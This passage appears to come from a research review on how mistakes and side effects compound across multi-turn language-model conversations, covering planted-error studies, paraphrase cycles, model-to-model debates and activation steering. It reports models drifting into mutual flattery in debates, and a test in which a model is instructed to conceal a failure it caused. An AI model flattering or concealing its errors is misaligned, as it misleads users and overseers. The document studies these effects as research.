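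Arora and colleagues had GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia excerpts, up to a length of 512 tokens. They measured error as disagreement with a second, fine-tuned GPT-2 that stood in for human writers. The total error grew almost with the square of the length, but its excess over the lower limit was modest: 61% when the model always picked the most probable token, 39% with plain sampling and 25% with sampling at a temperature of 1.2. The upper limit is hundreds of times higher than the lower limit.

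He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, using a design similar to the running-sum experiment. They had a model continue either human text or its own text and compared the results. Starting from human text improved the continuation by only about 1%, and the gap did not widen as the opening grew from 20 to 60 tokens. Shuffling the words of the human text lowered scores more, and intact text led to scores 6% to 10% higher than shuffled text. But this difference shrank as the model wrote more, an effect they call self-recovery.

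Some of the disagreement comes from the set-ups. He et al. mostly used plain sampling and short passages, while Arora et al. used longer passages and found the largest excess when sampling had little or no randomness. This can't explain all of it, because plain sampling also produced an excess of 39%. Still, self-recovery is compatible with self-conditioning. A model can return to normal prose after shuffled words, which are noise, whereas a hundred short answers in the same format, many of them wrong, look more like a pattern to continue.

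### Remedies

Sinha and colleagues tried several ways to stop self-conditioning. In one, majority voting, Gemma 3 12B produced several answers at each turn and they used the most common one. This helped only slightly, even with as many tokens as step-by-step reasoning would have used. They also told models to recheck their previous total before each answer. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the long checks filled up their context, and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on hardly changed, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

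Hiding old turns worked better. Gemma 3 12B lasted longer when it could see only the last few turns, and the fewer it saw, the better it did. The running sum suits this remedy unusually well because the latest total contains everything the model needs. Ordinary chats suit it less well, though perhaps not by much. Huang and colleagues found that keeping only the latest exchange often gave replies as good as the full history did, partly because 36.4% of users' messages made sense on their own. In tests by Li and colleagues, blanking out earlier replies raised scores slightly on average but lowered DeepSeek V3.2's score by 0.149 on a scale from 0 to 1. Old replies were also about as likely to matter as recent ones, so a rule that drops the oldest turns could miss the harmful ones.

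A developer can also replace the history with a summary of the current state. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested this in 100-turn conversations about budgets, stock and similar records, with questions that did not get harder over time. With the full history, the accuracy of three models fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns. When a separate program supplied a correct summary instead, accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher. The summary also shortened the context and gave the models the right figures, so we can't tell from this test how much of the harm came from the models' own mistakes.

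A second experiment by Şenol comes closer to an answer. Models received 48 math problems in pieces, either with their earlier replies in the context or with only the user's messages. GPT-4o-mini solved 69% with its replies and 90% without them, while Mistral-7B solved 6% with them and 35% without. Llama 4 Scout did about ten points worse with its replies, but that could have been chance. Mistral-7B often kept asking for more information at the last turn, when it already had everything. Its earlier requests had been reasonable, so a reply can do harm later even if it wasn't wrong.

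Reasoning before answering removed self-conditioning. With reasoning on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whatever the error rate in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. These models learned through reinforcement learning to get tasks right, which may weaken their tendency to continue a pattern. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. In the reasoning that the researchers read, the models did not refer back to their previous answers. Gemma 3 models that were asked to work step by step, with their earlier working still in the history, continued to self-condition.

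### Copied answers and inherited values

Reasoning may protect less well when the history already contains an answer to the question at hand. In the running-sum task, each turn has a new correct total, so the model can't reuse an old one. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers to a question in the history, then asked the same question again. On 43 problems about shapes, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 37% on average. Gemini's accuracy fell even though it could reason for up to 2,048 tokens. A higher limit might have helped, and the study does not separate the effect of the token limit from the effect of having an answer to copy.

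Copying clearly plays a part in smaller models. On difficult science questions with four options, Nam and colleagues planted a randomly chosen wrong option and checked how often the models' wrong answers matched it. By chance, they would match about a third of the time.

| Model | Matches after 2 planted replies | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 45% | 94% | 98% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70% | 90% | 99% |
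| Qwen2.5 7B | 67% | 83% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 72% | 77% |
| Qwen3 4B | 87% | 90% | 94% |

The larger Gemma model was no more resistant than the smaller one after ten planted replies. The models' accuracy on a question without planted errors was also only weakly related to their accuracy on the same question with them.

Nam and colleagues reduced the effect by training small models on prompts that contained planted mistakes. With three planted errors, Qwen2.5-3B scored 62.7% on social reasoning after this training and 46.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. On logical reasoning, the gain was only about three points. The training also did not reliably help models correct their own mistakes over several attempts.

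An old error can persist even if the model makes no new ones. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, a 400-step ledger task and scored each part separately. At each step the model numbered a record, added two figures and reported whether the record had appeared before. The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps, and the sums stayed fairly accurate. The model mishandled duplicates in 0.19% of steps in the first half and 1.1% in the second, partly because some repeats in the second half were much further apart. The counter stays accurate where the running sum fails, probably because adding 1 to the previous number is much easier than doing a lookup and a two-digit addition.

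Around step 100 of other runs, Serval changed the counter in one of the model's own lines to 10 more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the counter was still 10 too high about 20 steps later. In the carry-over equation, c is 1 and d is zero, so the error stays the same size. When each new message began with the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps. Under the scoring rule of the running-sum experiment, this error would hardly have lowered the score, because the model kept adding 1 correctly, even though users would have received a wrong number every time.

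Serval also put irrelevant text in front of every message and removed it from the history afterwards. This made the counter fail in all 20 runs. In a later set of shorter runs, the counter failed in 15 of 20 with the irrelevant text and in none when the correct count came after that text. A single correction after the first error was much less dependable. Of the 15 runs that received one, 8 recovered for at least five steps, and 4 of those later went wrong again.

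### What applies to interventions

An inference-time intervention can also leave flawed text in the history. Through the text path, a mistake affects later turns in the same way whether a researcher, an intervention or the model itself caused it. Self-conditioning is therefore a plausible way for an intervention to compound.

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) gives some direct evidence that mistakes in the history worsen later replies. It tested nine models as the controller in a real flight of 36 turns, using five system prompts that ranged from a brief role description to a long list of rules and examples. The most heavily scripted prompt did worst when models continued from their own replies, as mistakes accumulated. In one conversation, a model got stuck answering "Roger" and failed to hand the pilot over to the next control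 tower. When the history contained the real controller's words instead, performance recovered, and the model gave the right instruction and radio frequency at the same turn. But the real transmissions were also good examples to imitate, so removing the errors may account for only part of the recovery.

The planted-error experiments don't intervene on the model, so they can't show how often an intervention would cause mistakes. They measure what happens once mistakes are in the conversation, often far more mistakes than a mild intervention would produce. They also leave out the cache path, since the model processes planted text normally. Running the same design on steered conversations would fill some of these gaps (see "What tests of single replies miss").

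The running sum also has one right answer at every turn, while many side effects of interventions, such as bland or repetitive wording, are matters of degree. Nam and colleagues tested some questions without a right answer, and earlier replies strongly influenced the models there too. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro the same question 50 times, it gave about 49 different replies on average. With five copies of one of its own replies in the history, it gave about 8. On controversial claims, the three commercial models switched sides in 28% of replies if an earlier assistant turn took the opposite view, and in 18% if the user did. These replies weren't errors, so the influence of earlier text isn't limited to mistakes. But the researchers planted several copies of the same reply, and a slightly blander model would have much less to copy in an ordinary conversation.

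## Repeated paraphrasing and models talking to themselves

In the planted-error experiments, the user added new input at every turn. Without a user, a model's output can become its only input, so nothing from outside interrupts its tendencies. Researchers have built such loops by asking a model to rewrite its own text repeatedly and by connecting two models in a chat. Both often end in mode collapse, where the replies narrow to a few similar ones. The researchers call the end point an attractor, a mathematical term for a state, or a repeating cycle of states, that a process approaches from many starting points and returns to after a small disturbance.

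### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models repeatedly paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. The model saw only the latest version each time. The text settled into a two-round cycle, with each version resembling the one from two rounds earlier, even though many other wordings were possible. In one example from GPT-4o-mini, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in rounds 7 and 9 and "acts as a protection" in round 8.

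Wang and colleagues measured the cycle with the score

τ = 1 − average of d(T(i), T(i−2))

where T(i) is the text after round i and d is the edit distance, the share of characters that one would have to change to turn one text into the other. A perfect cycle scores 1. GPT-4o scored 0.81, Qwen2.5-7B 0.86 and Llama-3-70B 0.60. For comparison, a single paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68, so a score of about 0.3 would mean that versions two rounds apart were no more alike than that. A text that had simply stopped changing would also score 1, but the researchers compared every pair of rounds and found that the odd rounds resembled each other, as did the even ones.

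The cycle probably has two steps because a paraphrase has to differ from its input, and the version before that input both differs from it and is text to which the model already assigns high probability. Over the rounds, consecutive versions became easier to predict from each other. When the prompt also showed the previous version, so that the new one had to differ from both, the cycle lengthened to three steps. Other reversible tasks cycled too, with scores of 0.87 for translating back and forth and 0.65 for making informal text formal. In a chat, the model's context includes the whole history, which might lengthen a cycle without preventing it.

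### Attempts to break the cycle

Wang and colleagues tried several inference-time interventions on the loop. Raising the temperature made the versions differ more, but the two-step cycle remained until the text turned into nonsense. Picking one of four prompts at random each round didn't break the cycle. Neither did alternating between four models, which suggests that the models settle on many of the same wordings. A longer prompt requiring varied grammar and sentence structure lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.80 to 0.67, still well above 0.3.

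The researchers also edited 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73. Random insertions and deletions lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. In the carry-over equation, a small change of wording has a carry-over below 1 because the next paraphrases mostly undo it. The effect of an intervention that slightly alters one reply might fade in the same way, while an intervention that acts in every round could shift the cycle.

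Changing how the program chose between candidates helped most. In the standard set-up, the model wrote ten paraphrases per round and the program kept the most probable one, itself a decoding rule that favours predictable text. Keeping a random candidate weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning. Keeping the least probable one also weakened it, but the text drifted further from its original meaning. A chatbot normally writes one reply, which is closer to the random choice, so the main scores probably overstate how strongly text would cycle under ordinary sampling.

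### Debates between models

Two models in conversation have more freedom than a model that paraphrases, but their exchanges can still become repetitive. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), this happened in many conversations between two models that exchanged replies of at most 50 tokens with no instructions and no shared memory.

Ko and Geiping (2026) used a more natural task in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. Two models debated 20 controversial topics, such as free college and the death penalty, for 20 turns each. Their system prompts gave one model a reason to support the proposal and the other a reason to oppose it. The two sides were copies of the same model in self-play and different models in mixed play.

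The debates tended to turn into agreement. An AI judge scored each message's agreement with the previous one from −1 to 1, and the average rose from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three. Wording also became more repetitive, and this mode collapse was severe for some models and slight for others. On a measure of overlap between consecutive messages, from 0 to 1, the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models levelled off between about 0.67 and 0.85, while Grok and Claude rose only from about 0.13 to 0.2. In one debate on school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite ended up trading compliments in almost the same words.

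### What the separation score shows

Ko and Geiping also asked whether each model has a characteristic place where its conversations end. They converted every message into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding) and subtracted the average for the topic, so that debates on different topics could be compared. The last message of each self-play debate is its endpoint. For a model A, they calculated the separation score

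S(A) = D(A, B) / W(A)

where W(A) is the average squared distance of A's endpoints from their own centre, and D(A, B) is the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B, the rival model for which this distance is smallest.

| Model | Separation score | Spread across topics, last turn ÷ first turn | Pull towards partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
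| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus (10 turns only) | 1.84 | 2.59 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.31 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.48 | 0.52 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1.51 | 0.59 |

All eight scores are above 1, which Ko and Geiping take as evidence that every model has its own region. But the score can't be below 1. The average squared distance between two groups of points is always the sum of three parts, so that

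S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + g²) / W(A)

where g is the distance between the two centres. Two models with exactly the same scatter of endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that, because their nearest rival is Gemini Flash, whose endpoints lie close together. Even the top score of 4.08 owes only about 1.1 to the distance between centres. Another 2.0 comes from the wide spread of the nearest rival, GPT-4o mini, and the remaining 1 is automatic.

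Other results give better support for separate regions. On a clustering measure that runs from −1 to 1, grouping the endpoints by model scored 0.07 and grouping them by topic scored −0.03. Randomly shuffled model labels almost never scored as high as 0.07, so the model influences where a debate ends, though only weakly on this measure.

In a control run, both copies had the neutral role of "discussant", and their conversations still moved apart by model, so the assigned sides alone don't explain the regions. Ko and Geiping also repeated some debates with three random seeds, which ended in similar places. They present both controls only as plots, so it's hard to judge how close the match was.

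"Attractor" may still be too strong a word. If conversations on different topics were converging, they should grow more similar over time. This happened for three models, but for the other five the conversations were less similar at the last turn than at the first. The conversations were also still moving away from their opening topics at turn 20, so some had probably not settled yet.

### Which partner changes more

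In mixed play, the two endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than the same models' self-play endpoints. The range was wide, from 68% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for Grok with Gemini Flash. To find out which partner had moved, Ko and Geiping calculated

α = (m − s(A)) · (s(B) − s(A)) / ‖s(B) − s(A)‖²

where m is A's endpoint when it talks to B, and s(A) and s(B) are the self-play endpoints on the same topic. A value of 0 means that A did not move towards B's usual endpoint, and 1 means that it moved all the way.

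Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.27, and its partners usually moved further than it did. Nemotron moved 0.54 further and GPT-4o mini 0.51 further, but Qwen moved only 0.04 further, which could be chance. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, although it had only one partner. These values are probably somewhat too high, because s(A) is the starting point and also helps define the direction, so random variation between runs looks like pull.

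The judge's scores show that some of this pull was toward flattery and commentary on the conversation itself. Claude Haiku often made such comments, and their share in its partners' messages was on average 15 percentage points higher than in self-play. Gemini Flash Lite, Qwen and GPT-4o mini similarly increased their partners' flattery. A habit can therefore pass from one speaker to the other through the text path, and some models pick up habits much more readily than others.

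### Claude talking to Claude

The best-known example of a model talking to itself comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic's safety and testing report for the model. Anthropic connected two copies and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other effusively and used spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with emoji or near-empty messages instead of sentences. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it did not train the model to behave this way.

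The word counts come from 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, and "eternal" in 99.5% of them, 54 times on average. The spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5% of conversations, but 2,725 times in one of them.

When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before reaching the spiritual language, emoji and silence. This simple intervention prevented most of the collapse without changing what the model tended to talk about.

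Newer models' conversations end differently but still get stuck. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic ran 200 such conversations with each of several models. The bliss ending occurred in 32% of conversations for Claude Opus 4.1 and in none for models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Claude Opus 4.6's conversations ended in exchanges of single emoji 57% of the time, and 55% of Mythos Preview's ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the conversation itself the main topic in 50% of cases, which matches the habit Ko and Geiping observed in debates.

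Other companies' models have their own end points. In a 2026 forum post, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, two copies of GPT-5.2 kept refining a template for a "Growth Contract" that neither could fill in. The starting point also affects where a conversation ends up. *Mapping LLM attractor states* (Bricknell, 2026) found a group of sensual endings for DeepSeek-V3, after about 20% of the opening conversations had bordered on pornographic, but no such group for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

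### Does each copy amplify the other?

The system card offers no mechanism for the bliss state. Alexander (2025), in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, suggests that Claude has a slight leaning towards spiritual topics that is too small to notice in an ordinary answer but accumulates when two copies keep answering each other. Alexander compares it to asking ChatGPT to reproduce the same picture hundreds of times, until the people in it become caricatures. Ko and Geiping describe a stronger version of the idea, in which each copy returns the other's tendency slightly intensified.

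The two forms correspond to different values in the carry-over equation. In the weaker form, each reply adds a small push. If each reply adds 1 point on a scale of 100 and 97% of the existing effect carries over (c = 0.97), the tendency reaches about 20 points after 30 replies and levels off at 33. In the stronger form, c is above 1, and the tendency grows by itself until it reaches some ceiling. Either form would look like a steady drift into bliss.

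Nobody appears to have tested either form directly, and Alexander calls the explanation "just a theory". Researchers could adapt the design of the planted-error experiments by writing partner messages with more or less spiritual language, then measuring whether Claude's reply is more or less spiritual than the message it answers.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Ko and Geiping had the models rate their own opinions after every turn. In the debates with neutral roles, each model settled at its own level of support instead of becoming steadily more extreme, so models don't amplify every tendency. The newer Claude models still get stuck even though the spiritual theme has gone, which suggests that the repetition has a separate cause. In the comments on *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, the post's author proposes that long self-talk weakens the effects of chat training, returning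 the model to its earlier habits. The author cites the Olmo models, whose end states were closer to raw repetition at early stages of this training.

A commenter on the post compressed the transcripts to gauge repetition, since repetitive text shrinks more. GPT-5.2's conversations with itself shrank by a factor of about 11, but its conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shrank by a factor of only 3.8. This was a quick calculation, and the files may differ in other ways, but a different partner could plausibly slow the collapse by bringing in text that the model wouldn't have written.

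### What changes when a user is present

A human user usually brings even more new material, such as questions, corrections and changes of subject, so we can't infer from self-play how often ordinary chats collapse. In Anthropic's automated safety tests, Claude Opus 4 reached the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations, even when it had a specific role or job. But the other speaker was often an AI auditor, which may be easier to draw into that state than a person. Long conversations with users can also cause persona drift (see "Holding a model to its trained persona by capping activations").

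The amount of new material the partner adds probably matters more than whether the partner is human. Anthropic also tested what Mythos Preview does when the user repeatedly sends only "hi". After about seven turns of confused replies, the model started a diversion, often a story with a growing cast of animals, and elaborated on it for 50 to 100 turns. Its replies eventually shrank to one or two emoji or another "hi". The user's messages added almost nothing, so the model was mostly building on its own text.

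Settling into a pattern is also different from getting worse. In the paraphrase experiment, the models with the strongest cycles tended to best preserve the original meaning. In the debates, the wording became more repetitive, but the similarity in meaning between consecutive messages stayed flat or fell for several models. The free conversations gave the models no task to fail at. Narrower replies would be a loss to someone who wants fresh story ideas, but might not bother someone who wants a contract clause worded consistently.

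## Steering at every turn

Activation steering pushes a model in the same direction at every token of every reply, whereas two copies of a model in conversation have only their own text to build on. In 2026, three groups of researchers followed steered models over conversations of 5 to 20 turns. Their experiments are the most direct evidence on compounding so far because they measure the side effects of a real intervention rather than planted mistakes.

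### What steering leaves in the cache

The simplest method, additive steering, adds the direction v to the activation h of each token at one layer, with strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Steering alters every key and value cached in the layers above the steered layer, while those cached below it are the same as they would be for the same text without steering. A token in the twentieth reply therefore attends to altered states from all nineteen earlier replies, and is also steered directly.

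Steering's effect through the cache may well level off once most of the context consists of steered tokens, because attention takes a weighted average of the stored values. If steering adds the same amount δ to every value, the average also moves by δ, whether the cache holds 100 tokens or 10,000. This argument is rough, because steering also changes the keys, and therefore the weights in the average.

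Even a shift that levels off can be large. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt that told it to hide a mistake it had made, then used additive steering to make it more honest. Steering only the tokens of the reply raised its honesty score from 24 to 38 out of 100, and steering the prompt as well raised it to 75. The reply's own tokens were steered equally both times, so nearly all of the extra 37 points must have come from the altered states of the prompt. Vitenko found almost no effect through the cache, but that test steered only about 1% of the tokens.

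Here the cache carried mostly the intended effect. A judge scored coherence, meaning how fluent and well organised the text was, at 91 with steering on the reply alone and 89 with steering on everything. In a similar test with compassion as the trait, the scores were 93 and 87.

### What strong steering does to a single reply

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models that were summarising chats, news articles and scientific papers. Each steering direction represented a topic, positive sentiment, toxicity or simple language, and a strength of 1 added the full average difference in activations between texts with and without the trait. Small strengths did little harm, but at strengths above 2, summary quality fell sharply in every model.

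As steering strength increased, the summaries first included invented facts that fit the steering direction, such as happy events that were not in the article, and then broke down into repeated words associated with the trait. Steering toward toxicity did the most damage, probably because safety training works against it, and lowered quality at strengths just above 1. Larger models could be steered more strongly before quality fell.

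*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports similar results for a wider range of traits, from personality to imitations of public figures. Steered replies scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for replies to prompts that asked for the trait. They scored 44.0 for relevance to the user's question, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for replies to two kinds of prompt.

Both kinds of damage could matter more in a chat than in a one-off summary, because an invented fact stays in the history, like a planted error, and repeated words make further repetition more likely. A steering strength that is barely safe for one reply might therefore be too high later, when the history already contains several slightly repetitive replies.

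### Twenty turns at a strength chosen for the first

Xenos and colleagues ran the longest of the three tests, using Qwen3-8B and five concepts, including textures, places such as islands, and negative reviews of art. They ran 30 conversations of 20 turns for each method. Each conversation began with an ordinary request, followed by 19 fixed messages that fit any subject and referred back to what the model had written. The cache, with its altered states, persisted from one turn to the next.

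A steering method's operating point is the layer and strength at which it runs. Xenos and colleagues used a fixed layer and tuned the strength for each concept on the first turn only. An AI judge then rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency. The table gives the percentage of replies that scored at least 1, averaged over the first three and the last three turns.

| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
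|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| Linear-AcT | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| CAA | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| RepE | 30 → 34 | 39 → 6 | 15 → 2 |
| PCA | 9 → 4 | 100 → 100 | 9 → 4 |
| SEA | 2 → 0 | 100 → 98 | 2 → 0 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| No intervention | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is plain steering with the difference between two average activations. About half of the replies steered with CAA expressed the concept throughout the conversations, but the share of fluent replies fell from 65% to 13%, which Xenos and colleagues attribute to repetition loops. Unsteered conversations with the same user messages stayed fully fluent, so the fluency gap grew from 35 to 87 percentage points. A developer who tested only the first few turns would have seen mediocre results and little sign that the method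 would become unusable.

Methods that expressed the concept more strongly did not always do more damage. Linear-AcT, which stretches and shifts the activations at several layers, produced the concept more often than CAA and lost only 7 points of fluency. PCA and SEA stayed fluent but hardly steered the model.

CCS, the researchers' own method, did best, but its text deteriorated too, with the share of replies that were not fluent rising from 2% to 17%. At the end it was 9 points ahead of the system prompt on the combined measure. With 30 conversations per method, that lead could easily be chance, but CAA's loss of 52 points is much too large to be chance.

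The decoding settings probably made the damage worse. The program always picked the most probable token (greedy decoding), with the repetition penalty off (1.0). Greedy decoding is especially prone to loops, so a chatbot that samples its words might lose less fluency at the same strength. The fluency scores are also fairly coarse. The judge read one reply at a time, so its scores did not reflect repetition of earlier turns. In a separate check on single replies, its fluency ratings correlated only weakly with people's (0.19), partly because people gave 77% of the replies the top mark. People still ranked the methods in the same order as the judge when concept, fluency and relevance were scored together.

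The carry-over equation gives a rough estimate of the size of the feedback. Here the side effect is the percentage of replies that are not fluent, starting from zero. For CAA, a fresh effect of 20 points per turn with a carry-over of 0.77 comes close to both the early 35% and the late 87%. With these values, the damage would have nearly reached its ceiling by turn 12. For CCS, a fresh effect of 1 point per turn with a carry-over of 1 gives 2% early and 19% late, against a measured 17%.

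These values are only illustrations, because two free parameters can fit almost any two figures and the 2% for CCS amounts to about two replies out of 90. They suggest that CCS may help mainly by doing less new damage at each turn, while the damage it does may carry over to later turns just as much. If so, fluency under CCS would keep falling after turn 20.

The experiment doesn't show how the damage carries over between turns. Every steered conversation had both steered text and an altered cache, so either could be responsible. Recomputing the cache without steering before each new reply would remove the cache's effect and leave the text's. The experiment also had no run in which steering began only at turn 20. A steered model may be more fragile when the context is long, even if the earlier replies weren't steered. The jump from 35 to 87 points makes feedback the more plausible explanation,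 especially since repeated text makes loops more likely to continue, but the design can't rule out fragility in long contexts.

### Why a purer direction may do less damage

The difference between two averages includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of texts. If most of the examples for a concept are about cooking, steering along that difference will also push the model towards cooking. Contrastive covariance steering (CCS) is meant to remove these accidental differences by comparing the concept with many others.

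The method first averages the activations for each concept and then takes the average of those averages. The difference δ between the target's average and this grand average is the starting direction. CCS then looks at how the examples scatter around the grand average. Let S(t) be a table of numbers (a matrix) that describes the scatter of the target's examples in every direction, and S(other) the average of the same table over the other concepts. CCS computes

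A = S(t) − r·S(other)

where r sets how heavily scatter in the other concepts counts against a direction. The leading eigenvectors of A are the directions in which the target's examples scatter most after that deduction. CCS keeps the part of δ that lies along them and throws the rest away. Cooking turns up in the examples for other concepts too, so most of it should go.

To check this, Xenos and colleagues took about 90% of a concept's examples from one group of topics. Without the filtering step, the steering direction pointed largely towards the topic (a cosine similarity of 0.85, where 1 means the same direction), and the steering score fell by 46%. With CCS, the similarity was 0.07 and the score fell by 12%.

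The directions themselves show the same problem. Researchers can feed a direction directly into the model's last step to see which tokens score highest. For the concept of programming with dates in Qwen3-8B, the top three tokens were "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests" for CAA, and fragments of date-handling code for CCS.

An impurity of this kind could compound over a conversation. Steering puts a few unwanted words into the first reply, the model reads them before it writes the second, and steering then favours the same words again. A purer direction would leave less unwanted text for later replies to build on. This is a plausible explanation for the advantage of CCS, but the skewed-topic experiment used single replies. Each method also ran at its own best strength, so CCS may have needed weaker steering to express the concept. Repeating the skewed-topic experiment over 20 turns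 and counting words from the unwanted topic at each turn would show whether the impurity grows.

### Steering only the tokens that need it

Another way to limit the damage is to leave a token alone when its activation already shows the trait. Herbster and colleagues compared additive steering at a fixed strength with two conditional methods. For every token, the program computes the projection ρ, which measures how far the activation lies along the steering direction. A simple classifier, trained on replies with and without the trait, supplies a boundary m. The three rules are

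fixed: h′ = h + αv

target: h′ = h + (s − ρ)u if ρ < m

mirror: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)u if ρ < m

where u is the direction v scaled to length one. The target rule moves a token to a set point s, which lies α standard deviations beyond the average for replies with the trait. With α at 1, the mirror rule reflects the token to the other side of the boundary. Both rules leave tokens at or above the boundary unchanged.

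Suppose that the boundary is 0, the fixed push is 4 and the set point is also 4. Three tokens with projections of −3, −0.5 and 6 then end up here:

| Method | Token at −3 | Token at −0.5 | Token at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Target | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Mirror, α = 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Mirror, α = 3 | 15 | 2.5 | 6 |

Fixed steering pushes the last token from 6 to 10, although it needed no correction. The last row uses the steering strength from the researchers' compassion test. At that strength, the mirror rule moves tokens well past a true reflection. The rule makes larger corrections to tokens that are further below the boundary.

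This matters over a conversation because each steered reply stays in the history. After several compassionate replies, the model may well write compassionately with little steering. More tokens will then start above the boundary, so a conditional method will do less and d in the carry-over equation will shrink. Fixed steering adds the same push however compassionate the text has become.

Braun and colleagues make a similar argument about single summaries, where steering earlier tokens may already have shifted the text enough. Their conditional rule leaves a token unsteered if it is further along the steering direction than the average example with the trait. This reduced the damage to the text but also weakened control over the trait.

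### Honesty over five turns and compassion over ten

Herbster and colleagues chose the operating points from single replies, as Xenos and colleagues had done. They looked for the strongest effect on the trait that kept coherence at about 90% or more of its level with a good system prompt. The single-reply scores, out of 100, were as follows:

| Condition (Llama-3.3-70B) | Honesty | Coherence in honesty test | Compassion | Coherence in compassion test |
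|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Bad system prompt | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Bad prompt + fixed steering | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Bad prompt + target steering | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Bad prompt + mirror steering | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

In longer conversations, a second, unsteered copy of the model played the user. The honesty test had 20 scenarios in which the steered model played someone responsible for a failure, such as publishing a secret access key. It had instructions in its system prompt to admit as little as possible, and the user asked about one hidden detail per turn for five turns. The compassion test had 40 conversations of ten turns each. The steered model had instructions to be dismissive, and the user played an overwhelmed person looking for support.

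All three methods kept the model honest or compassionate for the whole conversation, and in the honesty test they also kept the text coherent. In the compassion test, coherence declined over the ten turns with fixed steering but not with the conditional methods. This decline was hard to predict from the first turn, when fixed steering scored 89 for coherence in the honesty test and 87 in the compassion test.

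The researchers measured repetition between turns by counting repeated four-token sequences and sentences that closely matched one from an earlier turn. In both tests, fixed steering produced the most repetition, followed by target steering and then mirror steering. In the honesty test, mirror steering produced about as much repetition as the unsteered model with the good prompt.

Repetition within a single reply is more informative, because a longer history doesn't automatically raise it. In the honesty test, it stayed below 5% for every method. In the compassion test, it rose from about 4% at the start to about 18% by turn 9 with fixed steering, rose less with target steering, and stayed level with mirror steering. Reply length may account for part of the rise, since longer replies would also contain more repetition, and fixed steering at higher strengths made compassionate replies much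 longer.

These conversations used random sampling at a temperature of 0.6, so steering can cause growing repetition even without greedy decoding. The repetition grew much more slowly than in the worst cases from Xenos and colleagues.

The researchers also measured how far the activations for steered replies lay along the steering direction at the steered layer. With fixed steering, the replies lay far beyond ordinary compassionate text from the start and stayed at about the same distance, even as the text became more repetitive. This is consistent with feedback through the words in the history, though altered states in the layers above could also have contributed. With the conditional methods, the replies lay much closer to ordinary text and moved closer as the conversation went on, which suggests that the rules did reduce the steering.

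The compassion test may have been harder simply because it lasted twice as long, but the user also brought in less new material. Every question in the honesty test was about a new detail, while a conversation about someone's distress can repeat the same feelings and words of comfort for ten turns.

Mirror steering raised honesty and compassion less than fixed steering did, so some of its lower repetition may come from milder steering rather than from its rule. Milder steering doesn't explain why target steering also produced less repetition than fixed steering, since the two had nearly the same trait scores.

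A conditional method also depends on a well-placed boundary. In Llama, the activations for ordinary exam questions fell near or below the honesty boundary, so target steering edited them as if they were dishonest. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test dropped from 82.2% to 65.8%, lower than with fixed steering. The same method lowered accuracy by less than one point on Qwen3.6-27B, where the traits also remained stable in the conversation tests.

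### When the steering wears off

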